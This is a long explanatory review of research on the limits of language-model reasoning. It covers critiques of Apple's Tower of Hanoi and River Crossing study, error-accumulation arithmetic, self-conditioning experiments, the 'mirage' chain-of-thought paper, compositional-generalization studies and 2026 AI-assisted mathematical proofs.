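The most damaging objection is that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. In the original version of the study, the boat held three people in all the larger puzzles. Within days, Lawsen published a comment pointing out that a boat that size can't get more than five pairs across, which an earlier mathematical proof had shown. Lawsen says Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote most of the comment.

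The models' failures on those puzzles are therefore not evidence of their ability or lack of it. Lawsen also writes that the models scored zero because they recognised that the puzzles were impossible, but he quotes no answer in which a model did so.

In the revision, Shojaee and colleagues restricted the analysis to fewer than six pairs. They argue that their conclusion stands because most models had already collapsed at three pairs with a two-person boat, a puzzle that has a solution. This reply is sound for the models they tested.

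That finding does not extend to all reasoning models of the time. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) at the Spanish National Research Council repeated the test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used only solvable puzzles and ran each one ten times. The model had little trouble with puzzles that used a two-person boat, and it reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a four-person boat.

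That last result is less impressive than it sounds, because the puzzle takes almost no planning when the boat holds four. Two pairs can cross together, one pair can bring the boat back, and these two trips can repeat until everyone is over, without separating anyone from their agent. For 100 pairs, this takes 197 crossings. The hardest puzzles for Gemini were much smaller, with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences work and no simple pattern produces a solution.

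So puzzle size is a poor measure of difficulty in River Crossing. But the 100-pair result also shows that a reasoning model could write out nearly 200 moves without a mistake if the pattern was simple enough.

### Answers that did not fit

The second objection is that long Hanoi answers exceed a model's output limit. Lawsen estimates about 10 tokens per move. Fifteen disks need 32,767 moves, or about 328,000 tokens, which is about five times the 64,000-token limit in Apple's study. The largest puzzle whose answer fits within that limit has 12 disks, and its answer takes up about 41,000 tokens before any reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues removed everything above 12 disks from the revised paper.

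The token limit cannot explain the failures at eight disks, where the answer takes about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit. An earlier version of Lawsen's comment assumed that models wrote out the whole list of moves again at every step, which would have put the limit at six or seven disks, close to where accuracy collapsed. Readers pointed out that models do not do this, and the correction removed the best evidence that a hard limit caused the collapse.

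Lawsen's revised argument is that the models stopped early because they treated the answer as too long. Lawsen cites a Hanoi answer someone posted online, in which a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This may well explain some of the failures. But a model that abbreviates its answer leaves out moves, whereas Shojaee and colleagues report wrong moves, typically in the first fifth of the solution.

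Lawsen also tried asking for a function in the programming language Lua that would print the solution for 15 disks, which is shorter than a list of the moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this in under 5,000 tokens, with what Lawsen calls very high accuracy. Lawsen gives no exact figures and acknowledges that there were too few trials for firm statistics.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that they would learn nothing about reasoning from a program, because standard solutions to these puzzles are probably in the training data. They compare their test to a calculus exam, where the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method. This is a fair reason to ban programs from a test of reasoning. But it also weakens the case that models fail these puzzles because they don't know the method, since a model that can reproduce the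 method evidently knows it. For someone who just wants the puzzle solved, Lawsen's approach is clearly better.

A smaller objection concerns Blocks World. According to Lawsen, the original prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than a solution of any length, although the simulator accepted longer ones too. The prompt printed in the revised paper asks only for a sequence of moves.

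### Solving the Tower of Hanoi in stages

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested whether long answers were the problem by splitting the Tower of Hanoi into stages that needed shorter ones. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position and asked for a fixed number of moves, then started the next request from the resulting position. They ran ten trials for each size from three to ten disks.

Gemini still failed consistently from about eight disks. In a second version, two copies of the model took turns and could see each other's moves. The pair did worse and started having trouble at four disks. They usually made only legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the solution.

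In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) examined individual moves. Their model made each move through a software tool and saw the new position before choosing the next one. This neither prevented nor delayed the collapse. As the puzzles grew, the model's choices moved further from the best moves, but also further from random ones. Su and colleagues conclude that the model increasingly settled on one habitual choice and did well only when that choice happened to be right.

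Together these experiments rule out answer length as the main cause, but they leave two other explanations open. The models may not have known which move to make from a position in the middle of the puzzle, as the looping and habitual choices suggest. Errors may also have accumulated, since splitting a 255-move puzzle into stages does not reduce the number of moves that have to be right.

Apple's researchers attribute the drop in effort on harder puzzles to a basic limit on how models use thinking time, while Lawsen attributes it to models cutting long answers short. In the staged Spanish experiment, the tokens used per request also dropped once the puzzles became too hard, although each request asked for only a fixed number of moves. Avoiding a long answer cannot explain that drop. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suspect that the model somehow detects that a puzzle is too hard and stops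 early, but nobody has tested this directly.

### How small errors add up

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separates planning, which is deciding what steps to take, from execution, which is carrying them out. It argues that the models Apple tested had the right plan, since they followed it correctly for many moves, but failed in execution.

The basic arithmetic is simple. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, whatever came before, and never corrects a mistake. The probability that it completes *H* steps without an error is *p* multiplied by itself *H* times, or *p*ᴴ. To find the length it can complete with probability *s*, set *p*ᴴ = *s* and take logarithms:

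*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance (*s* = 0.5) of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9% it has an even chance of completing 693. The gain of 0.9 percentage points in accuracy per step makes the achievable task ten times longer. The same calculation gives the chance of solving each Hanoi puzzle without a mistake.

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% accuracy per move |
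|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Practically zero | 2% |

Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a constant error rate per move makes accuracy fall steeply as disks are added. Such a collapse does not by itself show that the model's method broke down at a particular number of disks.

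R1's results fit this account well. Its 18.2% success rate with eight disks corresponds to about 99.3% accuracy per move. At the same accuracy, it would succeed in about 3% of attempts with nine disks, so 25 attempts would often all fail.

Claude's results don't fit a constant error rate well. According to Marcus's reading of Apple's graphs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved somewhat under 80% of seven-disk puzzles and almost none with eight. Even if it had solved only 60% with seven, a constant error rate would predict about 36% with eight. Claude also sometimes made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks, though it got through more than 100 moves with 10. If the error rate were constant, the number of disks wouldn't affect how far it got. Something else must have changed as the puzzles grew, and the drop in effort is an obvious possible cause.

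Shojaee and colleagues ran a different test of whether long answers are to blame. Models normally choose each token partly at random, but they made R1 always choose the most likely token. R1 then collapsed at eight disks instead of nine, which shows that random choice was not the main problem. The result doesn't count against the execution account, because a model can still make mistakes when its most likely token is wrong.

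### Errors that lead to more errors

To study execution alone, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning and no outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model receives one or more words and must add their values to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after both is 57.

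They first tested standard models, and reasoning models with thinking switched off, by giving them one word per turn. All but the smallest got the first turn right nearly every time, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. The same kinds of model could look up words or add pairs of numbers over many turns with almost no mistakes. Most of the difficulty came from doing both while keeping track of the total.

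The error rate also rose as the task went on, contrary to the simple formula. There were two possible reasons. The growing length of the conversation might have been enough to confuse the models, or the models might have been affected by seeing their own mistakes. To find out which, the researchers rewrote the conversation history:

1. They replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones in the same format, and chose what share of them would be wrong.
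2. They then gave the model its next word, usually looking at turn 100.
3. They counted the new answer as correct if the model had added the right value to the previous total, even if that total was itself wrong.

The third step matters because otherwise one mistake would make every later total wrong. Even with an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length had an effect. The models also made more new errors when the history contained more errors, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They think this happens because training rewards a model for continuing a text in the way it has been going, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more.

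Larger models were more accurate over long tasks, but they were just as prone to being thrown off by earlier errors. Three very large standard models, including DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but their accuracy fell as the researchers added errors to it.

Thinking removed the effect. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. This might be because reinforcement learning rewards success more than consistency with earlier text, or because the system deletes the working from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn afresh. Deleting old turns also helped models that did not think. Telling models to recheck their earlier totals worked less well, because they made mistakes in the rechecking or ran out of space.

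Reasoning models may still be prone to self-conditioning within a single long answer. The experiment tested mistakes in earlier turns, but a model listing 255 Hanoi moves writes them all in one turn, with any wrong moves still in its context. Claude's tendency to stick with an early wrong attempt looks similar, though Shojaee and colleagues did not test for self-conditioning.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks by reading notes on failed attempts at three tests of AI agents. They judged that something like it was involved in roughly 20% of failures in answering research questions, 33% in online shopping and 48% in simulated household tasks, but they caution that such judgements are subjective.

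### How many steps a reasoning model can take

In the last part of the study, the models received many words at once and had to return the total in a single turn. The table gives the largest number of words each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column shows the corresponding error rate per step, calculated with the formula.

| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied errors |
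|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Over 100 | Fewer than 1 in 450 |

DeepSeek-V3, the standard counterpart of R1, completed only a few steps when it had to answer directly. Thinking made a very large difference here even though each step was trivial, whereas it had seemed wasteful on Apple's smallest puzzles.

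All of these models were available by the summer of 2025, yet GPT-5 completed five times as many steps as the next best model. The puzzle size at which the models Apple tested collapsed is therefore probably not a fixed limit of the technology. But the step counts don't transfer directly to other tasks, because adding numbers is easier than most work. The order doesn't matter, and a model could in principle add several numbers at once. Sinha and colleagues therefore also tested matrix multiplication, in which each result depends on the one before, and found that thinking helped greatly there too.

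### A million moves without a mistake

If the trouble is execution, checking each step should allow much longer solutions. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. It used gpt-4.1-mini, a small standard model from OpenAI, and no code for choosing the moves.

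The system makes a separate request for every move, giving the model only a general strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position. The system discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since such answers are more often wrong. It repeats the request until one of the remaining answers has appeared three more times than any other.

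If a single answer is right with probability *p*, and wrong answers all agree with one another (the worst case), the right answer wins by *k* votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

When *p* is 0.999 and *k* is 3, voting picks the wrong answer about once in a billion moves, so the chance of any error over the whole puzzle is about 0.1%. Without voting, the same model would have practically no chance of finishing.

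The calculation assumes that mistakes in different answers are independent, which was nearly but not entirely true. One move took 18 rounds of voting to settle. Voting also works only if the right answer is the most likely one. Sinha and colleagues found that voting helped little with a model that had to answer without working through the problem first.

The result also supports the execution account. The error rate per move stayed about the same as Meyerson and colleagues added disks, so a move in a tall tower was no harder than one in a short tower. But the researchers gave the models the strategy and divided the task into steps. The models in the Spanish and American experiments had to choose moves from the middle of the puzzle on their own, which probably explains why they still failed when going one step at a time. Besides making execution errors, they seem to have had trouble working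 out where they were in the solution.

### Puzzles and long tasks in 2026

Newer models still collapse as puzzles get larger, though the point of collapse has moved. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro, on nine puzzles. Three came from Apple's study, and the others included Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. The models had to give full solutions in a strict format. They did well on small versions, then lost accuracy abruptly, often by more than 50%, at a size that depended on the puzzle. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. Dai and Fan found a similar abrupt fall in a much simpler task, counting.

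Utsho and colleagues treat an abrupt fall in accuracy as a sign that models use rules of thumb, and say that genuine reasoning would get worse gradually. But they also point out that in the Tower of Hanoi, if each move has a fixed chance of being right, success falls sharply as disks are added. A careful solver with a small, constant error rate would therefore fail their test for genuine reasoning. The token limit also stayed the same as the puzzles grew, so some failures on the largest puzzles may be answers that ran out of tokens.

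The Tower of Hanoi is no longer a useful test of models that can use code, since models could already write a program to solve it in 2025. Long tasks with no standard program are a more informative test of models with tools. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) gave models 46 long tasks to carry out by typing commands into a computer. The best model, Grok 4.5, completed 13 (28.3%), and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 7 each. Partial progress was much more common than completion. Grok's average score, which gives credit for it, was 0.51 out of 1.

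*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested models on everyday computer work. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20% to 24% of tasks that last under 45 minutes, but no model finished more than 10% of tasks that last 137 to 163 minutes. With credit for partly completed work, the two models scored about 49% overall.

Accumulating errors would produce this pattern of high partial scores and few finished tasks. But the pattern is weaker evidence for that explanation than the running-sum results, because longer tasks are also harder in other ways. They may require more planning, or information that is not visible on the screen. Both tests date from the summer of 2026, before GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so they probably understate what the best models can now do.

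### What the study still supports

The study's narrowest finding has held up best. Reasoning models from early 2025 made mistakes in long, exact procedures well before they reached their token limits, even when the prompt contained the method. Success on a small version of a task was therefore poor evidence of success on a larger one. The 2026 results suggest that this is still true, though the failures now begin at larger task sizes.

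Shojaee and colleagues also suggest that current methods may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", which goes further than their evidence. The point of collapse varied greatly between models released within a few months of each other, and a small standard model completed a million moves when a system checked each one.

Whether execution errors count as failures of reasoning depends partly on the definition of reasoning. Apple's researchers include following logical steps reliably, and by that standard the models they tested reasoned badly. Sinha and colleagues use the term mainly for working out what to do. Both groups agree that the models could follow a correct method for a while and then make mistakes.

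In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus calls the paper "pretty devastating" and concludes that models like Claude and o3 are very unlikely to lead to human-level AI. He concedes that many people also fail at the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, but answers that people invented computers to do such work reliably. That is a good reason to use an ordinary program when one exists, but language models can write that program, so it is a poor basis for predicting how far they can go.

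## Does the "mirage" paper show that step-by-step reasoning is pattern matching?

The paper shows this only for models trained on a few combinations of letter puzzles. Those models copied the pattern of their training examples and failed when a test differed even slightly from them. But models that other researchers trained on more varied puzzles solved longer and unfamiliar ones, and in 2026 AI systems proved mathematical results that nobody had proved before. A model that learned from patterns can evidently still solve new problems.

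### What the paper claims

The data a model learns from seldom exactly matches the questions people later ask it. Researchers call this difference a distribution shift, where a distribution is the set of possible cases and how likely each one is. For example, if a model trains only on four-letter strings and someone then gives it a five-letter string, the distribution has shifted. Machine-learning systems of every kind tend to do worse after a shift.

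Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* that a model writes steps resembling those in its training data, and that these steps lead to right answers only while the questions also resemble the training questions. Even a moderate difference from the training questions can produce what they call "fluent nonsense". They conclude that a chain of thought is a sophisticated form of pattern matching rather than logical inference, and that its success depends on the data, not on the model's size or design.

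Researchers at Arizona State University posted the first version of the paper in August 2025. The published version appeared in July 2026 in the *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics*. The central claim is as strong as before, but the evidence is broader. The first version relied on small models built like GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The published one adds a third kind of letter puzzle and larger models, two of which are fine-tuned versions of well-known open models. It also has a limitations section, where the researchers acknowledge that the puzzles may not capture the richness and ambiguity of ordinary language.

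### Two operations on a string of letters

Zhao, Tan and colleagues trained models from scratch on data they generated themselves, in an environment they call DataAlchemy, so that they could be sure which test questions were new to a model. Each puzzle is a short string of letters with one or more markers, each of which stands for an operation. Rotation replaces every letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A. Shifting moves every letter one place along the string, and the last letter goes to the front.

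To rotate and then shift APPLE, a model has to do the following:

1. Rotate each letter. A becomes N, each P becomes C, L becomes Y and E becomes R, which gives NCCYR.
2. Shift the result by one place, which gives RNCCY.

The model writes NCCYR and the remaining marker as its chain of thought, then RNCCY as its answer. (This follows the rule in the paper's first version. The published version shifts letters the other way, so the answer would be CCYRN.) A program can check every step, so the researchers could test huge numbers of puzzles.

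The small model in the paper's first version had 4 layers and represented each token with 32 numbers. The published paper lists 68,000 parameters for a model of that shape. GLM-5.2, one of the models tested on AA-Omniscience, has about 11 million times as many parameters.

The table shows how often the small models got the whole chain right, including the answer.

| What changed | Practised in training | Tested on | Correct |
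|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The same operations | The same operations | 100% |
| The combination | Rotate twice; rotate, shift; shift, rotate | Shift twice | 0.01% |
| One operation | Rotate twice | Rotate, shift | 0% |
| Both operations | Rotate twice | Shift twice | 0% |
| The length of the string | Four letters | Two, three, five or six letters | 0% |

The third and fourth tests cannot distinguish reasoning from pattern matching. If the training data contains only the marker for rotation, even a perfect reasoner would fail, because it could not infer what the marker for shifting means.

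The other failures are more informative. When a model trained on four-letter strings had to rotate and shift IGLLQ, it answered with four letters, TYYV, instead of the correct five, TYYDV. Another model, trained to rotate twice, had to rotate AABD once to get NNOQ. It wrote eight letters of working and then turned the string back into AABD, as if it still had to rotate twice. Part of the trouble with length came from data preparation. Padding each training example with blank tokens did not help, but packing the text into segments in a way that varied its effective length did.

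Zhao, Tan and colleagues also changed the format by inserting, deleting or replacing tokens in the question. Accuracy fell steadily as they changed more tokens, and fell most when they inserted meaningless ones. Changes to the letters and the operation markers reduced accuracy more than changes elsewhere. Some of that extra loss is unavoidable, because replacing a letter with a meaningless token removes information the answer depends on.

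### Right steps with wrong answers, and the reverse

In the new-combination test, the models' reasoning steps were correct 100% of the time, but their answers were almost always wrong. An example from a related test shows what went wrong. The researchers trained a model only to rotate and then shift, then asked it to rotate HUSP twice. It correctly wrote UHFC after the first rotation, but then shifted the letters to get HFCU instead of rotating them again to get HUSP.

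The few right answers were coincidences. Rotating and shifting ANAN both give NANA, so a model can use the wrong operation on this string and still be right. Of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, 26 have this property, or 0.006%, which rounds to the 0.01% in the table.

The opposite mismatch appeared when the test reversed the order of the two operations. Models trained to rotate and then shift got 100% of the answers right but 0% of the working when they had to shift first. This was possible because the order of the operations doesn't affect the result. Shifting APPLE first gives EAPPL, and rotating that gives RNCCY, the same answer as before. The models still rotated first, as they had in training, so they wrote NCCYR instead of EAPPL as the intermediate step but reached RNCCY anyway.

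The third operation in the published version reverses the string, and doing this before a shift can give a different result from doing it after. When Zhao, Tan and colleagues trained models on these two operations in one order and tested them in the other, the models got none of the working or answers right. This supports the view that the earlier right answers did not come from understanding the instructions.

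The paper is strong evidence that these models followed a practised pattern, but weaker evidence about what chains of thought can do in general, because little in the training data favoured learning anything else. Before the test with two shifts, a model had practised three combinations, and the only one that began with a shift continued with a rotation. The rules "after a shift, rotate" and "do what the second marker says" therefore fitted every training example equally well. The models seem to have learned the first rule, which is wrong for two shifts.

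### How quickly the models recovered

Zhao, Tan and colleagues easily repaired the failure on new combinations by fine-tuning the models on data that included a few examples of the missing combination. Accuracy generally rose quickly even when these examples made up only about 0.015% of the data. New arrangements of letters were harder, and fine-tuning helped only if the examples were very similar to the test strings.

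Chengshuai Zhao told VentureBeat that businesses should treat such fine-tuning as "a short-term mitigation, not a long-term solution", because each new kind of question might need more fine-tuning. The paper calls it a patch that slightly widens the range of familiar cases.

But the small number of examples also counts against pure memorisation. The model could not have memorised the answers for all the strings it then got right, so it must have applied the new combination of operations to strings it had not seen it applied to. A natural explanation is that it already knew both operations and only had to learn that one could follow the other.

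### What the two theorems establish

The paper supports its experiments with a general limit on error. It measures distribution shift by a quantity called total variation distance, written Δ. To find it, take any group of cases, work out how likely the group is under the training distribution and under the test distribution, and subtract. The largest difference over all possible groups is Δ. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no cases in common. The theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

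test error ≤ training error + 2*B*Δ + *B*√(ln(1/*δ*) / 2*n*),

where *n* is the number of training examples and *B* is the largest error that a single answer can incur.

If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right one as 0, *B* is 1. Suppose also that the model makes no errors in training and that *n* is large enough to make the last term negligible. If Δ is 0.1, the theorem caps the test error at 20%. If Δ is 0.5, the cap is 100%, which doesn't limit the error. A combination that never occurred in training has a Δ of 1, which raises the cap to 200%.

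The theorem is therefore consistent with failure after a large shift but does not imply it, because a model that followed the rules perfectly would satisfy the same inequality. The factor of 2 is larger than necessary for errors between 0 and *B*, but removing it would still leave the cap for a new combination at 100%. Separately, the last term is valid only for a model chosen without reference to the training examples. A model that memorised those examples would have no training error but could fail on new questions even without any shift.

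A second theorem does predict failure, but only because it assumes most of its conclusion. It gives each puzzle a novelty score, which rises with each unfamiliar letter or operation and rises again if their combination is unfamiliar. Under the theorem, the chance of success falls at least exponentially as the score rises above a certain threshold. The proof assumes that each novelty independently multiplies the chance of success by a fixed fraction below one. Suppose a model solves 98% of familiar puzzles and each novelty halves its chances. Its success rate on a puzzle with two unfamiliar letters in an unfamiliar combination would then be 0.98 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 12%.

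The exponential decline follows directly from repeated multiplication, so the proof adds little to the assumption. The fraction could also be 0.99, in which case novelty would do almost no harm. There is also no real threshold, because the proof sets it at the logarithm of the success rate on familiar puzzles, divided by a positive number. No success rate exceeds 1, so the threshold is never above zero and the decline begins with the first novelty.

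*On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026), a theoretical paper on learning, addresses the disputed question more directly. It gives an example in which a chain of thought succeeds on test cases that do not overlap with the training cases at all. It therefore defines a model's error separately for each test distribution, without assuming that the error must grow with distance from the training data.

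### From toy models to large ones

Zhao, Tan and colleagues give two reasons to think their findings apply to the models people use. First, size made little difference. They trained models of two designs, with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, and all of them got worse in similar ways as the shift grew. Second, two much larger models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, behaved the same way after fine-tuning on the letter puzzles.

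| Test after fine-tuning | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar operations | 100% | 100% |
| New combination of known operations | 8.52% | 0.01% |
| One operation (two in training) | 0% | 0% |
| Three operations (two in training) | 0% | 0.26% |
| 5% noise in the question | 32.3% | 9.96% |

These results counter the objection that the original models were too small. But fine-tuning may have caused the rigidity. It ran for 24,000 rounds of 128 examples each, about 3 million examples counting repeats, all of the same narrow kind. Afterwards, neither model could do tasks with only one operation, which are easier than the two-operation tasks it had practised. The models seem to have overlearned a template, and the result is little evidence of how they would do if someone explained the two operations in plain words.

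In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, a blog post about the paper's first version, Goedecke objects that the puzzles involve computation and not reasoning, because there is one procedure to follow and nothing to decide. Reasoning models often write "Wait" and try a different approach, and a model trained only on perfect chains of letters has no way to do that. This is a good reason not to treat the puzzles as a test of reasoning in general. Still, most reasoning includes carrying out known procedures, so a model that has learned to shift letters but can't do it twice in a row has a real weakness.

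Goedecke also points out that people rely on templates, get distracted by irrelevant details and reason badly outside their own field, yet the paper compares models with an ideal reasoner who doesn't exist. This is a good objection to the word "mirage", which implies that genuine reasoning would have none of these faults. It is a weaker objection to the experiments, because most people who can shift four letters can also shift five.

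Large models showed some of the same dependence on familiar data before reasoning models existed. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested GPT-4 on coded messages. The model correctly decoded "Well, if they don't come, so be it" when the code moved each letter 13 places, but decoded it as "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it" when the code moved each letter two places. Both codes follow the same simple rule, but the 13-place version is about 60 times more common on the internet, where people use it to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions.

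*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), a follow-up in which models wrote out their steps, found that memorisation still affected the results. It also reported "hallmarks of true reasoning". So a single model may do some reasoning and some pattern matching on the same task.

### Models that do combine what they have learned

*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, by Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), provides the most direct counter-evidence. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from the same family as the one used in the Arizona study, on similar puzzles. The puzzles used five kinds of operation, such as reversing a string or substituting symbols, on strings made from six possible symbols. After every step, the model wrote out the current string and the remaining operations. The table gives its accuracy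 on puzzles of different lengths.

| Training examples | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Three steps | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Three and five steps | 100% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| Three steps, final answer only | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |

A model trained only on three-step puzzles solved nearly four fifths of nine-step puzzles, provided it wrote out its working. Liang and colleagues also ran versions in which one operation appeared in training only on its own, never as part of a longer puzzle. Accuracy on nine-step puzzles was still between 67% and 87%, depending on the operation.

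The written steps helped because they recorded the current string and the list of remaining operations. When the researchers left these out of the training format, average accuracy on seven-step puzzles fell from 85% to 68%.

Even so, the model handled some lengths better than others. Its 99.3% on three-step puzzles corresponds to an error in about 0.2% of steps, and its 79.3% on nine-step puzzles to an error in about 2.5%. If the error rate per step had stayed at 0.2%, the model would have solved about 98% of the nine-step puzzles. It therefore shows some of the drop in accuracy at unfamiliar lengths that Zhao, Tan and colleagues describe, but in a much milder form.

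The variety of the training puzzles may explain why two such similar experiments turned out so differently. Five operations can form 125 different three-step sequences, and training on many of them should encourage a model to process each instruction separately. In the main tests, the Arizona models had been trained on at most three combinations. The models in both experiments wrote down the current string and the remaining steps, so that can't explain the difference. The fine-tuning also differed in other ways, and nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time.

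Liang and colleagues explain their result with a theorem of their own. A chain fails only if at least one of its steps fails. If each of five steps fails 1% of the time, then at most 5% of chains fail, whether or not the model has seen those five steps together. The exact upper bound on the whole task's error is the sum of the errors on the individual steps, multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of tokens in each step but not on the number of steps.

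Both theorems are about distribution shift, but Zhao, Tan and colleagues measure it over whole problems, while Liang and colleagues measure it over single steps. A combination that never occurred in training is as far from the training data as possible by the first measure, but its steps may all be familiar. For example, someone who can translate English into French and French into German can translate English into German without having seen an English-to-German example. Liang and colleagues' guarantee weakens if the steps are unfamiliar, and their theorem does not cover models trained by reinforcement learning.

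Several groups have tested reinforcement learning separately, with mixed results. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, report that reinforcement learning can teach a model new skills by combining ones it already has. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* supports this finding with an experiment in which the researchers knew all of the model's pre-training data. After training with an outcome reward, the model solved problems that the original model rarely solved even with far more attempts.

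*Select and Improve* (2026) describes its results as in tension with those of Yuan and colleagues. Its algebra problems have several parts chained together. Reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on problems with three to five parts if fine-tuning had included some two-part problems, but it made no difference if fine-tuning had included only single parts, even though the model could do each part. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found something similar with four-step string puzzles. Reinforcement learning on its own left accuracy below 3%. After a warm-up on combined examples, accuracy started at 40% to 48%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 50% to 61% with half as much training.

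These findings fit the explanation based on variety. Some models seem to need examples of combined steps before they learn to combine steps themselves, but after a few they can go well beyond those examples. The first row of Liang and colleagues' results is a partial exception, since a model trained only on single steps still solved most three-step puzzles.

The kind of combination matters too. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025), models had to reach a target number by doing arithmetic with a given set of numbers. They learned to handle larger sets and formulas with unfamiliar structures, but some lopsided structures remained difficult. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model wrote programs that simulate bouncing objects. Its success rate rose from almost zero to 60–70% on new combinations, such as a rotating box that also moves, but stayed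 near zero on kinds of motion that called for a new idea, such as perfectly repeating paths.

*OMEGA* (2025), which Zhao, Tan and colleagues cite in support of their view, found a less favourable result in mathematics. After reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter model often scored above 69% on separate skills, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that combined two skills. On problems that required a different strategy, its accuracy remained near zero in most cases. The bouncing-object study suggests that programs are easier to combine because their parts can be joined together, while a mathematical problem may require a new line of reasoning.

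### New mathematics in 2026

All these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, which have since produced the kind of result that small models could not. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, an old question about how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that the model solved it in a single attempt.

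Two harder cases followed. In November, a research system built by the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, using an Anthropic model that is not public. The theorem implies that, for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't get by with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026) reports that the system found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers the conjecture is named after, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, has also verified it.

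In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. The model constructed "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere under continuous stretching and bending but not under smooth deformation. The main result has a proof in Lean, according to *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, December 2026).

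None of these proofs could have been in the training data, because nobody had found them. They rule out the idea that models can only repeat solutions they have seen. They also make it hard to maintain that chains of thought break down after any moderate shift from the training data, since an unsolved problem in topology is presumably a larger shift than adding a fifth letter.

Each step of a proof may resemble steps in published mathematics, in which case the model never left its training distribution and the hypothesis survives. But the hypothesis then no longer implies that models fail on new problems, since a sequence of familiar steps can lead to a new theorem. Zhao, Tan and colleagues accept that the distribution shift is hard to estimate for commercial models, whose training data is secret. Without a separate measurement of that shift, the hypothesis predicts nothing, because one can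 decide whether a problem was familiar after seeing whether the model solved it.

Subbarao Kambhampati, also at Arizona State University, holds a similar view. He told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. He thinks the intermediate text makes a suitable continuation more likely, as muttering to oneself can bring back a memory, but does not necessarily describe how the model found its answer. He does not deny that the results are real, and called these "wondrous times". Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that the model that solved the unit distance problem was "reasoning like a human would". He cited the model's chain of thought as evidence, but OpenAI has published only a rewritten summary of it.

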